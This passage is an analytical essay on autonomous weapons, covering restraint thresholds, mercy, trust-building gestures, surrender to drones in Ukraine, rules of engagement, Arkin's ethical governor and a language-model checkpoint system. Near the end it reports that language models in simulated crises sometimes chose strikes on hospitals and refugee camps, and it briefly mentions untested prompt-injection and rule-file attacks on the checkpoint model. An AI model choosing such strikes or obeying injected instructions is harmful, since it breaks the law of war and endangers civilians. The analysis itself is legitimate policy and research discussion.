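The calculation assumes that firing always kills everyone in the car and stops any attack, and that an attack kills everyone at risk. If a concrete wall halves the guards' chance of dying, T falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold for the full car rises from 67% to 80%. A commander can therefore use a wall, as well as a robot, to reduce the risk of holding fire.

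It also assumes the guard must act now or not at all. A guard who passes the threshold with several seconds to spare should usually wait, because the driver may still brake.

Under the earlier assumptions, a flagged driver who ignored one warning had about a 4.5% chance of being an attacker, far below both firing thresholds for two guards. At that probability, the formula would favour firing only if a lone driver threatened more than 21 people, or if a car with four people in it threatened about 85.

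### Objections to the calculation

A robot posted at a barrier usually has people behind it. If the car could reach two guards asleep in a hut, T is 2 again and the threshold is back at 67%, whether a person or a robot holds the gun. CNA raises this as an open question for weapons that act in defence of people. The argument from self-preservation is therefore strongest when the robot is well forward of everyone else, and it weakens as the car passes the robot and gets closer to the people behind it.

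An armed robot may also be expensive, scarce or full of secret software, and a commander who has only one may be reluctant to let a stranger drive into it. If he values the robot at half a human life, the threshold for using force against a lone driver falls from 99% to 67%. If people learn that the robot never defends itself, they may start stealing it or blocking its path. The army would then be tempted to let it protect itself, which would remove much of the promised restraint.

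People choose every number in the formula, so the same problem affects them all. According to Roth, the Israeli military accepted up to 20 expected civilian deaths for one suspected low-level Hamas fighter. A machine given such a low value for civilian lives would not be usefully restrained, even though it would apply that value without emotion.

More fundamentally, the law doesn't sum harms in this way. With 99 people behind the barrier and a lone driver in front, the threshold falls to 1%, so the formula would favour killing someone who is almost certainly innocent. Neither legal standard permits that, and a large crowd doesn't make up for weak evidence about the driver.

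The formula can also require more restraint than the law does. With four people in the car and one guard at risk, the threshold for using force is 80% certainty. A guard who is 75% sure may well have a lawful claim to self-defence, and it seems harsh to ask him to risk death by holding back, but it is not harsh to ask the same of a robot.

Both problems suggest using the calculation only to further restrict when machines may use force. A machine would need to meet the threshold as well as the legal requirements, so a low threshold would never authorise a shot that the law forbids.

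### Mercy and the refusal to fire

Restraint sometimes means disobeying an order. Roth's main example is the 2011 uprising in Egypt, when crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square demanded that President Hosni Mubarak resign. In Roth's view, Mubarak's fall became certain when the army made clear that it would not fire on the protesters. Killer robots "would have had no such qualms", he writes, and with them Mubarak might have stayed in power. He adds that the states discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva are not addressing this danger, because their agreed report covers only war.

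The example supports only a limited conclusion, because the robots would have fired only if Mubarak, or someone loyal to him, controlled them. If the generals had controlled them, they could have refused to use them. But a ruler who relies on soldiers needs thousands of them to obey, and each can hesitate, desert or aim high. With machines he may need only a few operators, whom he can choose for their loyalty. Machines would therefore make a massacre easier to order, even if they were no more likely than soldiers to carry one out.

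People also commit atrocities under orders. Roth's own account of Gaza describes officers who routinely approved the targets that software gave them. CNA describes an observer at UN talks in 2017 who worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. The observer implicitly assumed that a soldier would notice and hold fire, which CNA calls unfounded in light of several cases in Afghanistan.

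In Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots’ Threaten Human Rights During War, Peace* (2025), Bonnie Docherty, lead author of the group's study of autonomous weapons, accepts that soldiers and police "often egregiously violate human rights" but argues that machines would be worse because people at least have the ability to uphold those rights. The value of that ability depends on how often people use it. For a driver at an ordinary checkpoint, a machine that reliably makes fewer mistakes could be safer than a soldier who might show mercy. In a crackdown, even a rare refusal to use force can matter a great deal because other soldiers may do the same.

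An engineer could give a machine a rule against firing on crowds. Anger and an officer's shouting would not affect the machine, so it might follow the rule more reliably than a frightened conscript would follow his conscience. But the machine's owner could remove the rule, and a ruler who wanted to fire on a crowd would be the most likely to do so. A government that wanted real protection would have to give someone else the power to change the rule.

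### Whether a rule of restraint is discretion

Suppose the machine is programmed never to fire when a bystander is within 20 metres of the target. In the market it holds fire, as a thoughtful soldier might. In one sense it has not exercised discretion, because it was never free to fire. The person who wrote the rule exercised discretion in advance by giving the machine stricter rules of engagement.

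Soldiers also have some of these choices made for them. McChrystal's order to leave compounds when it was safe mostly settled a choice his troops could already make themselves. Few people would say that the civilians in those compounds were worse off because the soldiers had orders to spare them. Orders also have an advantage over discretion, because a soldier who is free to choose whom to spare may favor people who look or talk like him.

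When a soldier or a machine holds fire because of bystanders or doubt, the driver probably has little reason to care whether a rule or a choice saved his life. He has more reason to care when nobody foresaw his case. If a woman in labour is screaming in the back seat, a soldier who hears her can see at once why the car is speeding, even if no instruction mentions childbirth. A machine with a fixed list of reasons to hold fire would do so for this reason only if the list included it.

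Engineers might build a machine that recognises reasons to hold fire that it was never given, which would be closer to the discretion soldiers have. The commander would then find it harder to predict when the machine would hold fire. This is less alarming than a machine that finds new reasons to shoot, but the guards asleep in the hut would still want to know what reasons might lead it to let a car through.

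## Exchanging signals to build trust

Restraint can calm an encounter only if the other side notices it, and a driver may never find out that a soldier decided not to fire. In a trust-building exchange, one side makes a small gesture of restraint at some risk to itself, then waits. It goes further if the other side responds with a gesture of its own. Otherwise, it can stop, having lost little.

At the barrier, a guard might lower his rifle once the car slows down. The driver might answer by switching on the interior light so the guard can see who is there, and the guard might wave him forward.

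### Osgood's proposal for hostile states

The psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known version of this idea for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought reciprocity already drove the arms race, since each side answered the other's military moves with its own. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a report in Harvard's student newspaper, describes him telling a campus disarmament group that this habit of responding offered some hope. He wanted each side to answer the other's conciliatory moves in the same way.

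Under his proposal, one government announces a small concession, invites the other to answer, and carries it out on schedule even if the other has promised nothing. It takes bigger risks later only if the other side reciprocates. The concessions should be easy to check and should vary, from scientific exchanges to disarmament. The government always keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so the other side can't ruin it by cheating.

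President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a test ban treaty within two months. This is weak evidence for the method, because they had been negotiating a test ban for years and Kennedy announced new talks in the same speech.

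A patrol facing a crowd has seconds rather than the months Osgood's governments had, so it can't announce a gesture much before making it. A crowd also has no government to answer for all of it, and a few people may want a fight, so the patrol has to judge a mixed response in which some people step back while others keep coming. Osgood's condition that the side making a gesture must still be able to defend itself if the gesture fails carries over easily, because soldiers who lower their rifles still have them.

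### The crowd near the mosque in Najaf

On 3 April 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Chris Hughes led 130 American soldiers along a street in Najaf, in southern Iraq, towards the mosque that holds the tomb of Ali, one of the holiest places in Shia Islam. Lacey reported in *With The Troops*, for TIME, that the local imam had asked the Americans to protect him and the mosque but had not told the crowd outside. A CNN correspondent, whose account appeared in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said the soldiers were heading for the ayatollah's house on the same street. Either way, the crowd had good reason to think the soldiers were going to the mosque.

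Agitators, whom Iraqis later identified as members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party, shouted that the Americans were storming it. People began to chant and shake their fists. Hughes ordered his soldiers over a loudspeaker to kneel and point their weapons at the ground. They all did so within seconds, and he then told them to smile.

Lacey wrote that the tactic helped to win the crowd over. But in CNN's report, quoted by the blog Daily Kos, some Iraqis backed off and sat down while many more kept yelling and blocking the road. Hughes then announced that his troops would withdraw and let the crowd calm the situation itself. He returned the next day to a much calmer population, according to the Toledo Blade's *Army makes adjustments in effort to prevent abuses* (2003).

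The kneeling probably gained time, and the withdrawal ended the confrontation. This doesn't follow Osgood's method exactly, because Hughes got only a partial answer to his first gesture and then made a much larger one. He could do this because he gave up only a visit that he could make the next day.

Hughes had to understand what the crowd was angry about. Banking on Baghdad, a book on the history of Iraq, describes people shouting "In city—yes" and "Mosque—No!" while a thin line of clerics tried to hold them back. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that 2,000 to 3,000 residents had greeted Hughes and his troops with chants and salutes the day before. So the crowd objected to where the soldiers were going, and Hughes could satisfy it by leaving.

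Hughes also had to recognize that the usual steps would make things worse. In CBS News' *A Calm Colonel's Strategic Victory*, he said even a single warning shot in the air would have led to a massacre. He also thought damage to the mosque could turn every Shia in Iraq against the coalition. A camera could have recorded the raised fists and the advancing crowd, but it would have captured little of what he needed to know.

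The gesture was believable partly because it needed no translation. At another Iraqi mosque, an American staff sergeant kept telling demonstrators in English, which they didn't speak, that his patrol meant no harm. TIME reports that he lost his temper and said, "I have the weapons. You back off." The marines retreated safely, but his words hadn't helped.

Kneeling also put Hughes's soldiers at some risk, because a kneeling man is slower to move and a man whose rifle points at the ground needs perhaps another second to use it. Troops about to storm a building would be unlikely to accept that risk. Lowering the weapons was essential, because soldiers also kneel to shoot. Since everyone knelt at once, the crowd could see that the commander had ordered it and that it was more than the goodwill of a few soldiers. The smile was the least informative part, since people can smile while planning to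 attack.

Najaf is still a single success, and one man with a rifle in the crowd could have made it a disaster. Nobody has counted the patrols that tried something similar and failed, so the case can't show how often kneeling works.

### Contact before and after an incident

Trust is usually built more slowly and less dramatically. Hughes later ran an area of about 13,000 square kilometres south of Mosul, and described the work in an interview for the United States Institute of Peace's *Iraq Experience Project* (2004).

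Earlier, in the city of Hillah, he had offered electricity and food first, but people there wanted petrol. He found this odd until he realised many of them wanted to drive to find out whether their relatives had survived the war. An army can easily make a generous gesture that the other side doesn't value.

In the north, Hughes started a weekly meeting of mayors, sheikhs, doctors and school heads, which moved from town to town. The mayors assumed the Americans could supply anything. Hughes drove them to his headquarters, showed them where he slept, and fed them army rations and hot water. After that, they demanded less. The visit worked much like kneeling in the street, because the mayors could check his claims for themselves.

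By Hughes's own account, his area had no killings or attacks from May to early July 2003. He added that violence came up from the south months after he left. Geography and timing may explain the calm as much as the meetings do.

Explaining checkpoint rules in advance can also be part of an exchange. An army might tell local drivers to stop at a white line, switch on the inside light and keep both hands on the wheel, and promise that the guards will then lower their weapons. Each side then knows what the other should do and can see whether it does it. Attackers will hear the rules too, so the army should publish what drivers must do but keep its exact triggers for escalation secret. A bomber can still obey every instruction until he reaches the guards, so if they are going to lower their weapons, drivers must stop far enough from the barrier to protect the people there.

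After soldiers have harmed someone, an apology and a payment may keep the relationship from collapsing. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could generally pay up to $2,500 for a death, to express sympathy without admitting fault. A family may take the payment as an insult if nobody explains what happened or changes anything. Hughes's experience suggests that effort matters too. When fathers brought him photographs of missing sons, he sometimes sent soldiers with them to search the places where the sons had last served. The soldiers found few answers, but by his account the attempt was enough for the families.

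Hughes also thought the unit that fought in a town shouldn't stay to rebuild it. A new commander can apologise for a death and truthfully say the men responsible have gone. An army would find this harder to say about a robot. If a sentry gun kills a driver and the army replaces the gun with an identical one, the family has no reason to feel safer. The army would have to change the software and show people what had changed.

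### What a robot's gesture is worth

A soldier who lowers his weapon in front of a crowd gives up some of his own safety, but a robot that does the same gives up very little, and its motor may be able to raise the gun again faster than anyone can react. If policing rests on trust, as Amnesty International argues, this is a handicap for a machine.

The odds method used earlier for drivers also works for a crowd judging a patrol, with the patrol's gestures as the evidence. Suppose the crowd starts with a 20% belief that the patrol is peaceful. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

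| Gesture | Peaceful patrols that make it | Attacking patrols that make it | Crowd's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer shouts that he means no harm | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A robot lowers its gun | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| Soldiers kneel and lower their rifles | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| A robot drops its ammunition in the road | 20% | 2% | 71% |

Peaceful patrols make one of the last two gestures much less often than the other, but the two are equally convincing because an attacker would rarely make either. A robot's gesture can therefore be as convincing as the soldiers' if the robot gives up something an attacker needs.

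A robot that disarms to build trust must do so in a way that people can check. A message on a screen saying that the gun is off is about as convincing as a shouted promise, because nobody in the street can inspect the software. The robot could instead eject its magazine, or swing its barrel into a bracket that only a person can unlock by hand. Even then, people would have to believe that it carried no second weapon and that no armed drone was overhead. The gesture would be believable because it would make the robot harder to re-arm if the crowd attacked the soldiers behind it, but a commander might refuse to allow it for the same reason. A robot that never carried a weapon would avoid this problem.

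Over time, a machine may earn trust better than people do, because it can follow a published rule more consistently. Suppose an army announces that its sentry robot will never fire at a car that has stopped behind the white line. After thousands of uneventful stops, local drivers would have a record to judge the robot by.

The promise still depends on the robot's ability to tell when a car has stopped. Since the army can change the robot's rules at any time, it would need to announce changes before they took effect. Copies of the robot would also share a reputation, because good conduct or a single broken promise at one checkpoint would be evidence about every other checkpoint with the same software.

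### Surrendering to drones and robots in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, people have had actual exchanges with machines, usually at the risk of their lives. In September 2022, Ukraine launched a programme called "I Want to Live", which Russian soldiers can contact by phone, website or messaging app to arrange a surrender. That December, Ukraine's military published a video on how to surrender to a drone. Meduza's *Ukraine General Staff posts Russian how-to video for guided surrender* (2022), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Schneier's *How to Surrender to a Drone* (2022) describe the short exchange set out in the instructions.

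| What the soldier does | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| Contacts the programme, then goes to the agreed place on time | Arrives during the agreed period |
| Looks at it and raises his arms | Moves up and down a few metres |
| Follows it | Flies at walking pace towards Ukrainian troops |
| Waits where he is if it leaves with a low battery | A fresh drone arrives, and he raises his arms again |

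The up-and-down movement is useful because it shows the soldier that someone has seen and accepted his gesture. A spotlight or siren at a checkpoint doesn't do this. A barrier could give a driver a similar response, for example with a lamp that changes colour when he brakes.

Surrenders without this preparation are more confusing. Funker530's *Drone Drops Instructions For Surrender To Russian Soldier* describes a video in which a soldier sees a drone drop something and runs behind a wrecked tank, expecting an explosion. He picks the object up, throws it away in case it has a delayed fuse, then picks it up again and finds a note telling him to follow the drone if he wants to live. He nods and follows. His fear was reasonable, since drones in this war usually drop grenades. In Boing Boing's *Amazing video of Russian soldier surrendering to drone in Ukraine* (2023), a soldier in Bakhmut pleads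 with his hands and seems to offer to tear off his insignia. An operator watching the video could work out what he meant, although no manual lists that gesture.

Soldiers have also surrendered to ground robots. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with exploding aerial drones and ground robots. As another robot approached, the Russians held up a piece of cardboard with a message that they wanted to surrender, and aerial drones guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* gives this account, which comes from the brigade. In January 2026, three Russians who had been attacked by drones came out with their arms raised in front of a robot armed with a machine gun, according to Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de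 luptă ucrainean*.

That robot can use AI to identify targets, but Tangermann's *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* describes such machines as remotely operated. None of these accounts reports that software accepted a surrender. Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”. Rușii se predau pe capete* reports that an executive at the manufacturer also suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby. He pointed out that the main advantage for the Ukrainians is that a man who pretends to surrender and sets off a grenade beside a robot destroys only the machine. A robot's operator can therefore accept a doubtful surrender when it might be too dangerous for a soldier to approach.

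The largest case is also the hardest to interpret. In late September or early October 2026, Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians during an operation that used armed robots dropped over 10 km behind Russian lines. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that CNN could not verify the claim. Some prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass, so hunger may explain their surrender better than anything the robots did. The video shows people guarding the prisoners.

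These men did not necessarily trust the machines, since many had just come under attack and had no good alternative. Ukraine also chooses which videos to release, so the videos can't show how often soldiers raised their arms and died anyway.

### How the surrenders failed

Several reported failures involved a drone other than the one the soldier was surrendering to. In *Russians used drone to eliminate their accomplice*, a Ukrainian brigade says that two Russians dropped their weapons and ran towards its positions, and that a Russian drone killed one of them. In Aktuálně.cz's *Rusové zaútočili na vlastního vojáka. Chtěl se vzdát*, another brigade says that a Russian drone wounded a man waving a white cloth while Ukrainian operators were trying to guide him to safety. Lenta.ru's *Бойцы ВСУ убили дроном пытавшихся сдаться в плен сослуживцев* (2026) relays a Russian soldier's claim that a Ukrainian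 drone attacked three Ukrainians as they surrendered. Outsiders have not confirmed any of these accounts, and both armies have an interest in telling them.

If they are accurate, the person may die even when the operator of the guiding drone keeps his promise. A checkpoint has a milder version of this problem. A driver who has done everything the first robot asked may meet a patrol 500 m down the road that knows nothing about it.

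Dagens' *Putin's troops killed by own drones in ceasefire horror* reports that during a ceasefire in Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, a Ukrainian brigade had three wounded Russian prisoners change into neutral clothing and began to evacuate them, partly to test whether Russian forces would respect the ceasefire. Russian drones killed all three. The side making a trust-building gesture is supposed to bear the risk. By its own account, the brigade put that risk on its prisoners, although the law of armed conflict forbids exposing them to unnecessary danger.

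The law also affects when exchanging signals protects a soldier. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) argues that a soldier who has contacted the programme but returned to his unit is still a lawful target. He becomes *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, once he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows it, as long as he doesn't attack anyone or try to escape. An autonomous weapon would have to detect when this happens and stop its attack.

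Whether people trust a machine's promise of safety also depends on what happens to them after they follow its signals. The Irish Times article *‘Alarming rise’ in Russian executions of Ukrainian prisoners* (2025) reports that UN monitors had recorded 79 executions of captured Ukrainians in 24 incidents since the end of August 2024. A Ukrainian soldier who knew this would have little reason to follow a Russian drone, however clear its signals were.

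### Experiments on trust and obedience

Lyons, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, showed 320 people a video of a robot that guarded an entrance, checked three visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. The researchers varied how reliable the robot was and what participants learned about its intentions towards people. Reliability affected how much participants trusted the robot, and both factors affected how trustworthy they thought it was. Participants were more willing to see it used by the military than in public places. This supports publishing what a robot is meant to do and making it do that reliably. But participants only watched a video, and might have felt differently if the weapon had been pointed at them.

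People may also obey a robot they have little reason to trust. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke, set off an alarm and had a robot show people the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. If drivers react the same way, a checkpoint robot that wrongly waves a car forward could send the driver towards frightened soldiers.

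Whether people trust a robot also seems to depend on how it looks and whether they are alone. In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot asked people to let it into a locked student residence at Harvard. Only 3 of 16 people on their own let it in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot appeared to be delivering food, 16 of 21 people on their own let it in. These samples are small, and a student holding a door open has far less to fear than a driver at a military barrier. The result is still a problem for an army that wants civilians to trust its robots, because an attacker could send a friendly-looking robot too.

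## Turning the rules into software

A promise made to drivers affects what a sentry robot does only if someone has written it into the robot's software. Armies have long had a similar problem with soldiers, because a rule on paper has no effect until it changes what a frightened 18-year-old does with his rifle. In the 1990s Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer, argued that the army was approaching this problem in the wrong way, and much of his argument also applies to engineers.

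### Legislating for soldiers or training them

Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, started from two opposite failures. In October 1983 a truck circled a car park beside the US Marine compound at Beirut airport, gathered speed and crashed through a wire barrier. One sentry crouched in his post, and another loaded his rifle but did not fire. The truck exploded at the headquarters building, killing 241 marines and sailors. The sentries had received contradictory rules, although Martins accepted that the disaster had several causes.

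The second failure happened in Somalia in February 1993, when Specialist James Mowris chased a man who was running away from his platoon. Mowris fired a shot that killed the man. He later said he had fired into the dirt as a warning. A court-martial convicted him of negligent homicide, though a senior officer later set the conviction aside. According to Martins, the platoon had not trained on the written rules and did not understand them.

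Martins blamed what he called the "legislative" model, in which lawyers write many rules and tailor them to each mission, soldiers receive the text shortly before they need it, and prosecutors enforce it afterwards. But working memory holds only about five to nine items, and people under stress fall back on familiar patterns. A colonel who had served in Somalia also wrote that after the Mowris prosecution some soldiers hesitated to fire even when someone was shooting at them, and that correcting this took weeks.

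Martins wanted the army to train a few standing rules through repeated scenarios. It already taught soldiers to clear a jammed rifle with the word SPORTS, whose letters stand for six actions in order. For the use of force he proposed RAMP:

- **Return** fire with aimed fire. A soldier may always repel a hostile act with necessary force.
- **Anticipate** attack. He may use force first, but only if he sees clear signs of hostile intent.
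- **Measure** the force. If time and circumstances permit, he uses only what he needs to protect lives and accomplish the mission.
- **Protect** only human life with deadly force, plus any property that his commander has designated.

A commander would add to these four rules for a particular mission instead of issuing a new set. He might name a hostile force under the second rule or list more steps under the third. Martins also drafted nine practice scenarios from real incidents. He thought a soldier would best learn when to skip a warning shot by facing a simulated truck speeding towards his comrades.

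Martins supported RAMP with a set of incidents and some research on memory and learning, which is weaker evidence than a trial of RAMP against the old rule cards would have been. RAMP also doesn't make it easier to recognise a clear sign of hostile intent, which is the hardest judgement a soldier has to make. Martins accepted that the only clear line is whether an attacker has fired first, and he expected the scenarios to teach soldiers how to judge other cases.

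### What carries over to machines

Martins's main objection to legislation is much weaker for software, because a computer can check a thousand rules in a fraction of a second and doesn't panic. His other objection, that no text can describe every situation, still applies.

Engineers have a choice much like the one Martins described. They can write constraints that the software applies the same way every time, or train a system on examples until it behaves acceptably, in which case nobody has written down exactly what it learned.

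However, a machine learns less than a soldier from the same training. A soldier starts with about 20 years' experience of how people behave and drive, including when they are late, so nine scenarios can teach him a lot. A machine trained on only those nine might learn to treat trucks as dangerous and cars as safe.

RAMP would need some rewriting for robots. Its first rule rests on a soldier's right to defend himself, which a robot doesn't have. Its fourth rule clearly answers a question that many rules leave open, whether a robot may kill to save itself. Under that rule the robot counts as property, so it could kill to save itself only if a commander had decided that the robot was worth killing for.

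### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write the constraints down is now mainly of historical interest. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), Arkin, Ulam and Duncan designed separate software that checks every lethal action in four steps before a robot takes it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that people generally credit them with the first working example of ethical reasoning by a machine.

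1. The robot's planning software proposes an action. The governor steps in only if the action is lethal.
2. The governor collects what the robot knows about the situation and turns it into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the zone".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. A prohibition rules out an action, such as firing on someone who is surrendering. An obligation is a case in which the robot's orders require lethal force.
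4. It permits fire only if an obligation applies and no prohibition is broken. Otherwise it blocks the action, tells the planning software to find another plan and notifies the operator.

If the rules don't cover a situation, the robot doesn't fire. This is a sensible default, but the scheme doesn't fit real rules of engagement well, because they mostly permit troops to fire and seldom require it. An engineer would have to decide which permissions to turn into obligations, and doing so would remove some of the soldier's discretion.

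Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the governor's logic did not have to be deep because the rules are so explicit in many cases. He had little idea whether the Pentagon would use the governor. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he told the science writer Paul Hyman. Arkin and a colleague later adapted the governor for conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

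### The inputs at the barrier

For the car at dusk, an engineer could write the whole check in a few lines:

The software should permit fire only if hostile intent is present, an attack is imminent, no lesser means will work, the driver is not surrendering, and the harm is not disproportionate.

Engineers can also prove that such a program does what it should. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes using model checking, a systematic search through the states a program can reach, to give guarantees about an autonomous aircraft's ethical decisions. At the barrier, such a proof could show that the governor never permits fire while "hostile intent is present" is false, but not that the statement is false whenever the driver is harmless.

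The table shows where the machine would have to get its inputs.

| Input | Possible source | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The car has crossed the line | Radar | Small |
| The machine gave a warning | Its own log | The log doesn't show whether the driver understood |
| Hostile intent is present | An inference from speed, place and behaviour | Most drivers who look suspicious are harmless |
| No lesser means will work | A prediction | Nobody can observe what would have happened |
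| The driver is surrendering | A camera | Raised hands may also be a question |
| The harm is disproportionate | A forecast of casualties and a judgement of what would justify them | People disagree about the judgement, and the two legal standards need different tests |

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concluded that no known ethical governor could do the reasoning needed to judge proportionality. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects more generally that someone or something has to classify the situation before the coded rules can apply, which is hard even for people when fighters wear no uniform. It accepts that robots might one day be statistically better soldiers, but any improvement would probably come from better classification, since the logic is already easy.

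The governor also needs each statement to be true or false, but a sensor system produces probabilities. In the earlier example, a flagged driver who ignored one warning had about a 4.5% chance of being an attacker. Somebody has to choose the probability at which "hostile intent is present" counts as true, and that number could easily affect more lives than anything else in the program.

Missing information can make the machine safer in one half of the check and more dangerous in the other. If the camera misses a weapon, the obligation doesn't apply and the gun doesn't fire. But if it misses a driver's raised hands, the prohibition doesn't apply and the gun may fire.

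An engineer could fix part of this by adding a third value, "unknown". An obligation would then apply only if the machine had confirmed that every condition was true, and a prohibition would lapse only if the machine had confirmed that its condition was false. At dusk, with reflections on the windscreen, the machine could hardly ever confirm enough to fire. In practice it would signal and warn by itself and leave force to a person, the same result as under the stricter legal standard.

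### A checkpoint run by a language model

A language model, an AI system trained on text, can read rules and reports in ordinary English and write plans or commands. It therefore seems to avoid the need to turn every rule into logic. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, built such a system for a simulated checkpoint with four gates, watched by drones, ground vehicles and robots. ("Internet of Battlefield Things" means networked military sensors and machines.) The system handles an alert as follows.

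1. An operator gives a command, or a drone sends an alert such as "Unknown vehicle approaching West Gate".
2. A search program compares the alert with 30 written rules and picks the three that match it best.
3. Another program combines the alert, the three rules, the position and status of each machine, and instructions on the format of the answer.
4. A language model writes a plan, which lists the machines and a command for each.
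5. A second instance of the same model, with different instructions, checks the plan against the rules.
6. If the plan passes, the software sends out the commands. The machines report back, and the second instance checks whether they did what the plan required.

Ten of the 30 rules are rules of engagement, and most of them would suit a cautious human guard. One reads, "If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring." Another requires the system to attempt de-escalation before containment or force. A third forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, which assumes that sensors can detect intent. The system should observe, identify and warn an unknown vehicle, and escalate only if it confirms a threat.

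When the commander changes the rules during a mission, someone can update this design by editing a text file, whereas a governor would need new logic and a trained system would need retraining.

The language model receives only the rules that the search program finds. In Solanki and colleagues' example of an unknown vehicle at a checkpoint, the program retrieves the unknown-vehicle procedure, the rule about identifying people before escalating, and a rule about restricted zones. It doesn't retrieve the rule about ambiguous intent, although the situation is highly ambiguous.

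The likely reason is that the search depends on wording. Part of each rule's score is the number of words it shares with the alert, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The unknown-vehicle procedure and the alert above share 2 of their 14 distinct words. The ambiguity rule shares none with the alert, so only the other part of the score, a looser comparison of the text, could put it in the top three.

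Martins kept RAMP to four rules because a soldier under stress can't remember many more. A computer could easily store all 30, yet this design passes along only three. Always including the six rules marked "critical" would be an easy improvement.

The rules can also conflict. One limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects that noncombatants are present, which is nearly always the case at a checkpoint among civilians. Read strictly, this rule would almost never allow the system to warn anyone, although the unknown-vehicle procedure requires a warning. Both rules have "high" priority, so their ranking doesn't determine which one applies.

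### Ten commands and four small models

Solanki and colleagues gave the same ten commands to four small language models on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The table shows how often the second instance judged the mission a success.

| Type of command | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, such as "hold all positions" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
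| Unknown vehicle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recovery, such as replacing a lost drone | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Several events at once | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy limits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These percentages look more precise than they are. With ten commands in five categories, some categories probably contain only one command, so a 0% score there would mean a single failure. Gemma's perfect record is also weak evidence of reliability. If the ten commands were a random sample of the work, a system that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about once in 18 attempts.

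Each model also checked its own plans, since the second instance was the same model with different instructions. It may well miss errors when checking that it made when planning. Gemma, the smallest of the four, may have produced the best plans or merely checked them too leniently. It also scored 100% on a stricter measure of rule compliance and correct execution, which makes leniency a less likely explanation. But that perfect score is hard to reconcile with its F1 score of 0.95, because F1 combines two kinds of error and reaches 1 only when there are none.

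The most serious gap in the test is that no command describes a driver who ignores a warning, and none is an order to fire. Four commands mention unknown vehicles, and others cover a lost drone, a resolved incident and a possible breach. The only explicit attempt to make the system break its rules is an order to send every machine to the east gate, which would leave the other gates unwatched. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about decisions on force, and only a little about moving robots between gates.

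All the tests also took place in a simulation, without sensor noise or an enemy. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might slip hostile instructions into the model's input or corrupt the file of rules, but did not test either attack.

The average time from command to completion ranged from 4.17 seconds for Gemma to 6.79 seconds for Qwen. In the earlier time budget, a guard had about 4 seconds to warn a car at 50 km/h and 0.65 seconds to warn one at 80 km/h. The figures aren't directly comparable because the system's times run until the simulated machines have finished the task. The decision alone took less time, although the model's computation was the largest part of the total. Better hardware would shorten the computation, but a real drone would need time to fly to the gate.

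The system also puts lower-priority events in a queue until it has finished the current one. If it queued a second car, that car could reach the barrier before the system began to process it. A radar wired directly to a siren would give the first warning much faster. The language model would be more useful for slower work, such as reassigning drones or writing the incident report.

### Language models in simulated wars

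Larger tests have given language models the option of using force, but as governments. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In each crisis, one model played six fictional nations, which chose three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions ranged from diplomacy to air strikes, and five were strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

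| Model | Crises with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 |

If every nation used all its actions, each crisis involved 252 choices, and choosing at random would have produced 42 civilian strikes on average. So all three models strongly avoided such strikes, but none did so reliably. A model can learn a strong tendency to obey a rule without obeying it every time, but the law doesn't allow even a few deliberate strikes on hospitals.

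The models also showed less restraint as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past strikes of that type. For strikes on civilian targets and on targets with both civilian and military uses, the average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values are useful only for comparing strikes with one another. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and the study had no human group to compare the models with.

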